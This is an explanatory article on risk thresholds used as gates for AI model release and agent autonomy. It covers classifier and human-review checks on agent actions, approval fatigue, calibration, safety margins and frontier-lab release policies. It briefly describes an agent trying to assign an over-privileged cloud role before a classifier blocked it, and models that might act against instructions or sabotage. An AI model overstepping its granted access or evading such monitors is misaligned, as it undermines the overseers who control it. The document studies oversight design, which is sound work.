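# Risk thresholds as gates for AI release and autonomy, and how people respond to them

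## Risk scores, thresholds and gates

A company that has trained an AI model must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what protections. Anyone who runs an AI agent (an AI model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages) faces a similar but smaller decision many times a day, which is whether an action may go ahead or a person should review it first. One way to make both decisions is to set a threshold in advance, measure the model or action, convert the measurement into a grade, and treat cases above the threshold differently from cases below it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used this method for decades, but AI companies and lawmakers adopted it only in the 2020s.

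Risk, in the usual technical sense, combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A *risk score* is a number or grade for how likely or severe the harm from a model, an action or some other case would be. A *threshold* is the score at which the treatment of a case changes. A *gate* is a rule that lets something proceed or stops it, depending on which side of the threshold it falls. *Release gates* govern whether a developer makes a model available, to whom, or with which safeguards. *Autonomy gates* govern whether an AI system may take an action without a person's approval.

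### One agent action and one model release

Claude Code is a software-writing agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands one at a time. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) checks the agent's actions instead. Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, as described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In one case inside Anthropic, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data, and the classifier stopped it from assigning a cloud role with full administrative control of the account.

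The classifier measures by taking in the proposed command and its context, including what the user asked for. It then scores the action by judging whether the command is destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Here the request and the role plainly did not match. The score is either acceptable or too risky, so comparing it with the threshold is trivial. The consequence is that the command does not run, and Claude has to find a safer route or ask the user.

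A finer score would also work. For a study of past sessions, Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant company-wide, irreversible damage. Anthropic used the scale only for research, but a rule that blocked every action graded 7 or higher would turn it into a gate. Auto mode also has a simple numerical gate. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

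Suppose a developer wants to release a model but worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer asks the model laboratory questions and has specialists mark the answers to produce a total score. The threshold might be that the model can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen, an example from *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief by the industry body Frontier Model Forum. If the model falls short of this threshold, the developer releases it. Otherwise, the developer adds safeguards, perhaps a filter on biology questions or a restricted list of customers, and assesses the risk again. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this loop of estimating risk, comparing it with a threshold, adding safety measures and repeating as the standard risk management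 process in other industries.

Either gate can make two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a harmful case that the gate or the reviewer lets through, and a *false positive* is a harmless case that they stop. Where to set the threshold depends partly on how serious each error is. False negatives are especially worrying in model testing, because a low score may only mean that the test was poor. The developer therefore has to *rule out* the dangerous capability, which means showing with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold. Because measurement is uncertain, a careful developer will also act at a lower level, before the model reaches the threshold. The distance between that level and the threshold is the *safety margin*, and Koessler and colleagues think it should be larger the more consequential and irreversible the harm.

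### Compute, capability and risk

Neither example specifies what the score should measure. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold for AI models, which measure different things and, in their view, should serve different purposes.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The best-known one is in the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model in that class based on other criteria. The threshold is based on training computation because more of it has, so far, tended to produce more capable models.

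Compute thresholds have practical advantages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute, that a developer can estimate the figure before building the model, and that outsiders who run or monitor the computing facilities may be able to verify it. No other threshold has all of these advantages. But the report also identifies serious defects. Models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts of compute. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so any fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. The amount of compute also does not show how people will distribute and use the model.

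The European compute threshold is already becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it although experts and EU governments had urged it to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, also uses training compute as its example of how a proxy for risk can fail. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones. Koessler and colleagues conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer scrutiny and some precautionary security, and should not determine whether a model is released.

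A *capability threshold* is defined by something a model can do, such as giving the pathogen instructions above, which serves as a proxy for risk. Developers can test for such an ability, with effort, and it is much more closely tied to harm than a count of arithmetic operations. In February 2025, the Forum called capability thresholds the most common kind in company safety frameworks, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that they were still the usual choice in April 2026.

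Capability thresholds don't account for factors outside the model. A model has the same capability score whether it is offered to the whole public or only to fifty vetted laboratories, but the risk differs. Koessler and colleagues list the missing factors: how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly argues that capability thresholds mostly indicate that a harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that affect how large the risk is. Leaving these factors out can make a threshold too strict as easily as too lax. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found this gap between capability and risk in OpenAI's framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but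 doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They sketch an AI version, with the numbers left blank, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Because these thresholds limit risk directly, they don't rely on a stand-in that could be wrong. A company can also express different dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths, to avoid accidentally being stricter about biology than about hacking.

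Nobody can yet estimate these quantities well. Aviation regulators have accident records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, but AI has had few incidents to learn from, so the estimates rely on risk models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. Many developers estimate marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that they choose different baselines. Two companies could therefore assign different risks to the same model without either miscalculating.

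Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is too much. It then maps how a capability could lead to harm and looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit without safeguards. That level becomes the threshold for day-to-day decisions. The company then doesn't need a new risk estimate for every release, although setting the capability threshold still relies on weak estimates.

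### Binding gates and advisory scores

Two organisations can use the same score and threshold and still have very different rules. Under a *binding gate*, what happens to a case depends only on which side of the threshold it falls. An *advisory score* goes to a person or board who may weigh it against other things. A gate is binding if a case on the wrong side of the threshold stays stopped when nobody takes further action.

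Some of auto mode's rules are binding. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command personally. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable but more flexible check. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of files and network access, and asks for approval when it needs to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that answers those requests. The user can approve a denied action for a single retry, which is an *override*, a person's decision to depart from what the score and threshold prescribe. The retry goes back through the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy does not let users overrule that class of denial.

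For releases, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. Crossing a threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who could hold a veto, or to run further evaluations with outside testers. They also accept that a company might leave a capability threshold in place even after its risk estimates suggest the threshold is too lax, because the benefits are large or the estimates look unreliable. But one of their own arguments for thresholds is that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable in hindsight, and an advisory threshold leaves them free to do so. A binding gate would prevent this, though it would also give the company more reason to produce a low estimate.

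Under European law, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is classified as posing systemic risk unless its provider can rebut the classification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the provider can do so by demonstrating, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no such risk.

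### Why a line changes conduct

Suppose there were no threshold and a developer paid a fee of *k* for every point of its risk score. Lowering the score by one point would save *k*, whether it went from 90 to 89 or from 50 to 49. Now replace the fee with a binding gate at 50, so that a score of 50 or more brings a fixed loss *F*, such as a blocked launch, and a score below 50 brings none. Going from 50 to 49 now avoids all of *F*, while going from 90 to 89 avoids none of it. The fee gives every developer the same mild reason to reduce risk, but the gate gives a very strong reason to those near the threshold and none to those too far above it to get under.

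Under the EU threshold, a small difference in training compute can lead to a large difference in duties. Two models trained with 0.99 and 1.01 times 10²⁵ FLOP differ by about 2 per cent, which is no evidence that one is more dangerous than the other. Yet only the provider of the larger one must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack, unless the Commission designates the smaller one too. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Checks on an agent's actions create a similar jump on a smaller scale. An action judged just acceptable runs at once, while one that falls just short may leave an overnight job idle until someone wakes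 up.

People respond to such a jump in three ways. Those with a case near the line try to get below it, sometimes by reducing the risk and sometimes by *gaming*, which means changing the score without a matching change in the risk. People also send cases elsewhere or hold them back, which alters the *case mix*, the mix of risks and types among the cases that one reviewer, system or channel handles. And those who still have a decision to make use their judgement differently once they see a score and a line, whether they defer to the result, override it or stop looking closely.

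## Choosing where to set the threshold

For an agent's everyday actions, an operator can calculate the threshold from three quantities: the cost *c* of having a person review an action, the loss *L* if a harmful action goes ahead, and the share *r* of harmful actions that the reviewer catches. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of causing harm. If it runs without review, the expected loss is *pL*. If it goes to a reviewer, the operator pays *c* for certain and still loses (1 − *r*)*pL* on average, because the reviewer misses some harmful actions. Review is worth its cost when

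*c* + (1 − *r*)*pL* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *c*/(*rL*).

The threshold is *c*/(*rL*). It goes up when review is expensive, and down when the harm is large or the reviewers are good. The derivation makes two assumptions that don't hold exactly in practice. The first is that the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about one in a hundred of the actions scored at a 1 per cent chance of harm would cause harm. The second is that reviewers never cause a loss by stopping harmless actions.

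### A worked example

A hypothetical agent performs 10,000 actions a week. Each review costs $4 and each harm costs $2,000. The actions fall into three bands by their chance of harm. The last two columns show the harm that reviewers would prevent if they caught 70 per cent or 13.6 per cent of harmful actions.

| Chance of harm | Actions a week | Expected harms | Cost of reviewing all | Harm prevented, *r* = 0.7 | Harm prevented, *r* = 0.136 |
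|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 | $36,000 | $12,600 | $2,448 |
| 1% | 900 | 9 | $3,600 | $12,600 | $2,448 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | $400 | $14,000 | $2,720 |

With *r* = 0.7, the threshold is 4/(0.7 × 2,000), or 0.29 per cent. The gate sends the 1 per cent and 10 per cent bands to a person and lets the rest run. This costs $33,400 a week: $4,000 for reviews, $18,000 for harm from unreviewed actions and $11,400 for harm the reviewers missed. Reviewing nothing costs $56,000. Reviewing everything costs $56,800, because the operator spends $36,000 on checking the safest actions and prevents only $12,600 of harm. Those checks would not be worthwhile even with a perfect reviewer, because the threshold would still be 0.2 per cent, which is above the risk of those actions.

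Now suppose that reviewers catch only 13.6 per cent of harmful actions, a figure from an experiment discussed later. The threshold rises to 1.47 per cent. Reviewing the 1 per cent band no longer pays, because it costs $3,600 but prevents only $2,448 of harm. The operator should send only the 10 per cent band to reviewers, for a weekly cost of $53,680.

The right threshold depends on how well people review, and an operator with poor reviewers should send them fewer actions. But adjusting the threshold recovers very little of the loss. Keeping it at 0.29 per cent with the poor reviewers would cost $54,832, so moving it saves about $1,150 a week, whereas raising *r* from 0.136 back to 0.7 would save about $20,000.

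To use the formula, an operator has to measure *r*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad outputs and replays of near misses into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Fifty planted cases would be enough for the example above. If reviewers caught 35 of them, the true value of *r* would probably lie between about 0.57 and 0.83. The threshold would then be between 0.24 and 0.35 per cent, and the same two bands would go to review anywhere in that range.

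The catch rate may also fall as the number of reviews rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. In a test set of 125 agent actions, with a reviewer who could handle 25 before tiring, the safest policy sent 64 per cent of the actions to review and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to review let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it isn't evidence of how quickly real reviewers tire. It does show that, if *r* depends on the workload, an operator can't measure it once and assume it will stay the same when a lower threshold sends more actions to review.

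*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, and that Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core weakness. The formula supports sending higher-impact actions to reviewers. If an action could cause $200,000 of harm instead of $2,000, the threshold with good reviewers falls from 0.29 per cent to about 0.003 per cent, so a person should see it unless the operator is almost certain it is safe.

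### Chow's rule and the cost of stopping harmless actions

An earlier version of the formula comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a problem of statistical inference and assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine does not name the character. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the cost-based model of this "reject option", and that paper led to what researchers now call Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the machine should answer only when the probability of the positive class is below *c* or above 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, one of the classes must have a probability above 80 per cent before the machine answers. The answer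 is the same whether that probability is 88 or 96 per cent, so the score only needs to put each case on the correct side of the threshold.

Chow's rule has two cut-offs because a wrong answer in either direction causes a loss. The agent formula has only one because it assumes that stopping a harmless action loses nothing. Under that assumption, the cheapest policy would be to refuse every action and employ no reviewers. If reviewers instead wrongly stop a share *f* of harmless actions, and each mistake costs *w* in lost work, review saves money when *p* is above (*c* + *fw*)/(*rL* + *fw*). If good reviewers stop 5 per cent of harmless actions at $50 each, the threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.46 per cent. If they stop 20 per cent, it reaches 0.99 per cent, and reviewing the 1 per cent band barely breaks even.

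A second cut-off appears here too once stopping an action has a cost. In the 10 per cent band, reviewing an action costs about $66 on average, including the reviewer's time, the missed harm and the occasional wrong refusal. Refusing it automatically costs $45, because nine times in ten the operator loses $50 of useful work. The cheapest gate would let the safest actions run, send the middle ones to a reviewer and refuse the riskiest outright.

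### Calibration

Chow assumed that the designer knows the probabilities exactly, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that this is rarely true in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) states that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. The models that check agents' actions are deep neural networks, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that accurate probabilities are especially hard to get from such networks.

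In the running example, bad calibration can cost more than having no gate. If the scorer reports a tenth of the true probability, the 1 per cent band gets a score of 0.1 per cent and runs without review, and the weekly cost rises from $33,400 to $42,400. If the scorer reports ten times the true probability, every action scores above the threshold and goes to a person, and the weekly cost rises to $56,800, which is more than the operator would pay with the gate switched off.

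To check calibration, the operator has to examine some of the actions that the gate lets through. This takes a large sample, because harm in the safest band is rare. If the operator carefully checks 300 such actions and finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.29 per cent, the operator would have to check about 1,050 actions and find no harm in any of them. A band with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would produce that result only about a third of the time. Harm rates can also change after the gate is in place, because the gate alters which cases arrive.

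People may also disagree about which actions count as harmful. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer marked 87 actions as safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was moderate (0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Because a model played all three reviewers, this figure is only a rough guide to how much people would disagree. Still, a scorer calibrated to one set of labels would be miscalibrated for another.

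Turan also directly assigned a penalty of 50 to allowing an action that a reviewer should block, and a penalty of 1 to asking about a safe one. If an action must be one of these two types and the reviewer is perfect, the formula gives a threshold of 2 per cent. On the test set, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person. This is unsurprising, since Turan had chosen hard cases and labelled two thirds of them as needing approval or blocking. In the running example, by contrast, 28 actions in 10,000 are harmful. A threshold tuned on a set full of dangerous cases could be far too strict for ordinary work.

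Some organisations choose a threshold without any such calculation. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) describes a procedure from Santander's AI lab for deciding which bank roles to automate. The procedure scores each role from 0 to 1 on four risks, such as loss of staff knowledge and exposure to regulation, and a score of 0.70 or more on any of them keeps people in the role in some form. The lab set the weights behind the scores by internal consensus. In three of four worked cases, the threshold could be raised by at least 14 per cent without changing the decision. The exact number may therefore matter little in those cases, but this doesn't show that 0.70 is right. A score of 0.70 doesn't represent a frequency of harm, so nobody can compare it with the cost of keeping the person.

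### Rare catastrophes

In principle, a developer could use the same arithmetic to decide whether to hold back a model, by comparing the cost of delay with the expected loss from a catastrophe (its probability multiplied by its size). If experts put the probability between one in a million and one in 10,000, and the damage between $10 billion and $1 trillion, the expected loss is anywhere from $10,000 to $100 million. By this formula, a delay that costs $5 million is worthwhile at the high end of that range but not at the low end.

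The agent's operator could narrow such a range by counting, since the example produces 28 harmful actions a week. A developer estimating the risk of a catastrophe has no such events to count. If the chance is one in 10,000 a year, ten years without a catastrophe are almost certain, and they would be almost as likely if the chance were ten times higher. The numerical estimates that exist often come from consulting experts, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The size of the loss is no easier to check, because it requires putting a price on thousands of lives. An average over many weeks also means little when the first loss may be irreversible.

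The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) nevertheless commits its signatories to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign it, and they can give their estimates as grades such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers.

Koessler and colleagues would use such weak estimates mainly to derive capability thresholds from a limit on risk, and then base release decisions mainly on those thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most one in 10,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. If analysts expect two groups a year to attempt such an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 20,000. Specialists then judge how much laboratory skill a model without safeguards would need to raise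 it that far, and that level of skill becomes the capability threshold. If the analysts expected ten groups, the permitted increase per group would be one in 100,000 and the capability threshold would be stricter.

The developer still has to guess the number of groups, but must now do so before a particular launch is at stake. Outsiders can dispute that guess separately from the test results.

### How other industries choose a number

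Before deriving a capability threshold in this way, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues looked at risk limits in several industries and found no good general guidance on setting them. The limits they report vary widely.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public, per plant-year | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
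| US rocket launches | Debris, toxic release and blast combined | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dutch nuclear plants | An accident that kills 10, 100 or 1,000 people, per year | 1 in 100,000; 1 in 10 million; 1 in 1 billion |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths, per year | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000; acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths, per year | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

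Regulators have set numerical risk thresholds in three main ways. Some look at risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. Most seem to copy another industry or country, which may be why so many use one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death. Copying gives no clear answer for large accidents, because the British and Swiss thresholds for accidents with 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. A few regulators weigh costs against benefits. The maritime industry worked out how much benefit should justify one death by looking at aviation, where it measured benefit by airline revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue would leave out benefits such as scientific advances.

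Under the Dutch limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, so the permitted number of expected deaths falls as accidents get larger. The Dutch regulator therefore treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than a hundred accidents with 10 deaths each, while a cost formula that multiplies probability by loss would treat them as equally bad.

The British nuclear limits leave a wide zone between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable". Many industries require an operator in such a zone to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Engineers call this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It gives operators a reason to keep reducing risk once it is below the upper limit, which a single gate doesn't. Critics find the standard vague and say it can lead to harmful caution and hold back innovation.

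Whoever sets a limit must also decide what it covers. US launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total almost unchanged. Risks also add up if an AI regulator sets a separate limit for each model. If twenty models each add one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each may meet its limit while the total rises by one in 5,000. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Measuring added risk against a baseline fixed at a past date would prevent it, but could hold back a careful developer while competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

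### Arguments for and against numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit connects a risk estimate to a decision, because the company accepts in advance what will follow from a high estimate. A company that only estimates risk can launch whatever the result. Numerical limits also let developers choose their safeguards, so a regulator need not write today's methods into law and developers have a reason to find cheaper or better ones. This flexibility makes more work for the regulator, because someone has to check each company's estimate, which takes expertise and may mean producing a second one.

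One objection is that a general-purpose technology has too many consequences for a developer to foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that tort and criminal law already deal with this problem, since contributing to a harm is not enough to make someone liable. A regulator could similarly count attacks carried out with the model's help but exclude harm to workers displaced by AI. This seems a sound answer, though the regulator still has to decide which harms to count.

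The incentive to produce low estimates is a more serious problem. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the forecast among outside assessors. For a biological weapon, different people would judge how much the model helps with the idea, acquiring materials, magnification, formulation and release, so no single assessor could easily rig the result. But this helps only if the assessors have no shared reason to please the company, because small biases compound. If the overall estimate is the product of five probabilities and each assessor goes 20 per cent too low, the result is about a third of what it should be.

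People also disagree about how to value lives, future generations and caution. Koessler and colleagues answer that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes that level down. This is a good reason to state a limit openly, but it doesn't settle who should choose it. Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators, who have more legitimacy and better incentives when outsiders bear the harm.

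Experts give moderate support to hard limits. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that it would be reduced if a third party set red lines and any model that crossed them was halted immediately. More agreed that incident reporting would reduce risk (70 to 91 per cent). The question about red lines covered limits on capability as well as on risk, and respondents had to assume competent regulators and good execution, so the answers don't show that numerical risk limits would work under ordinary conditions. Only about 8 per cent of the respondents came from industry.

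### The safety margin

A developer setting a capability threshold has to allow for errors in the test. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it can complete at least half of a set of hazardous tasks, so the limit is 0.50. The test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, about what chance would produce with 100 independent tasks. If the developer releases every model that scores below 0.50, a model exactly at the limit passes half the time.

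To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the developer has to act at a lower score. A normally distributed error falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average 5 per cent of the time, so the developer should act at 0.50 − 1.645 × 0.05, or 0.418, which leaves a safety margin of 0.082. For a 1 per cent chance, the developer should act at 0.384. These figures apply to a single test. A developer who could repeat the test until the model passed would be more likely to get a dangerous model through.

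The margin also makes harmless models fail more often. A model whose true score is 0.40 fails about 2 per cent of the time with the line at 0.50, and about 36 per cent of the time with the line at 0.418. Setting the margin therefore requires a judgement about how many false positives are worth accepting to avoid one false negative, which depends on how bad each error is, as in the agent formula. A larger test makes the trade-off easier. With 400 tasks instead of 100, the standard deviation halves, the line moves up to 0.459, and the same model fails only about 1 per cent of the time.

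Adding more tasks doesn't correct a biased test. Testers may use weak prompts or too few tools and so miss some of what the model can do, which is called *under-elicitation*. If this lowers every score by 0.08, a model exactly at the limit scores 0.42 on average and passes the 0.418 line about 48 per cent of the time, because the bias is nearly as large as the margin. To get back to 5 per cent, the developer would have to act at about 0.338 and would need some evidence of the bias's size, perhaps from how much earlier models improved when other people tested them.

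The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires signatories to set a margin that allows for random error, under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, and safeguards that users might get around or switch off. The Code gives no formula or minimum size for the margin, but providers must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for release would no longer hold.

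## Writing a release rule for a frontier model

A release rule needs more than a threshold and a safety margin. It also needs to specify which steps in a model's life the threshold controls, what evidence places a model above or below it, who makes that judgement, and what happens as a result. If the developer wants to allow exceptions, the rule needs to include the conditions for using them.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek have all published release rules for frontier models. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way in August 2026. In late October, however, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026)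 still cited the April 2025 version. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, posted a summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. The file was gone from its website a day later, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Saved copies and press reports preserve the main terms, but it is unclear whether DeepSeek still stands by them.

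### Which steps the rule covers

A rule that applies only at launch does not cover the harm a model could cause earlier. Before launch, thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or it could act against instructions inside the company's own systems. OpenAI's High and Critical levels partly address this. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. According to Help Net Security, the rules also call for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

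OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them on virtual machines, and has its strongest models try to break out. It can also halt research models' output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Once employees use a model for practical work, it may have access to Slack, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on real-time monitoring.

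Anthropic handles internal use mainly through disclosure. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has publicly analysed. Employees may therefore be using the model before outsiders learn about the risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 version goes further for models that could speed up AI research, extending the review that precedes an external launch to large-scale internal deployments.

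Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, needs separate treatment because the developer cannot take them back. Anyone who has the weights can modify the model and run it without the developer's filters. DeepSeek therefore assesses downloads separately from access through its website or its API, the connection that other programs use. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for the online service does not authorise publication of the weights. DeepSeek also switches off the service's protections when it tests any model it may publish, because the download would not include them.

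### What counts as evidence

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two separate reports. The Capabilities Report establishes whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers the design of the protections and checks on their effectiveness. The separation is useful because a company that mixed the two questions could treat a good filter as proof that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the filter later failed, nobody would have a clear record of which abilities it had been blocking. In November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

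Before October 2024, Anthropic's policy specified its tests more closely, including a sixfold buffer between evaluations and an example of spending 1 per cent of compute on drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped these details because particular methods could become outdated and because it didn't think the science could support a precise buffer. Version 3.4 of the policy instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic publishes its assessments in Risk Reports every three to six months, covering test results, safeguards, the remaining risk and the benefits that might justify it. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

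An argument can include evidence that the designers of a fixed test would not have anticipated, but two people are more likely to judge it differently. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good assessment. It had faced this problem itself by February 2026, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated AI research (Anthropic, 2026). It wrote that confidently ruling out that capability was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it wanted.

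A developer could combine a fixed test with a broader argument by letting the test trigger the full assessment automatically and basing the final judgement on the argument. The trigger could be an early-warning test like Google DeepMind's, which has "alert thresholds" set to leave a safety margin. Staff could still dispute what the result means, but the company would have to investigate.

### Where the threshold lies

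OpenAI defines its levels by what a model would make possible. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world systems without human involvement. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Evaluators have some discretion in interpreting words such as "many" and "hardened", but the definition doesn't depend on what competitors release.

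Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A separate threshold covers AI systems with enough trust, access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, particularly inside AI companies.

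Its threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Suppose developers' computing power and the efficiency of their methods each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the speed, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

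Version 3.4 clarified that the overall pace of progress has to rise. If progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI, but AI kept it at a factor of 9, AI would account for a large part of the progress, but the second test would not be met. Anthropic reasons that progress in this case might only continue at its old rate, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. It also admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

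DeepSeek assigns levels by comparing a model with others in cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model is L1 if it performs below the strongest available open-weight model, L2 if it matches or exceeds that model but falls short of the global frontier, and L3 if it reaches the frontier. This way, DeepSeek doesn't have to estimate the absolute danger of every model. A model may add little risk if people can already download a more capable one.

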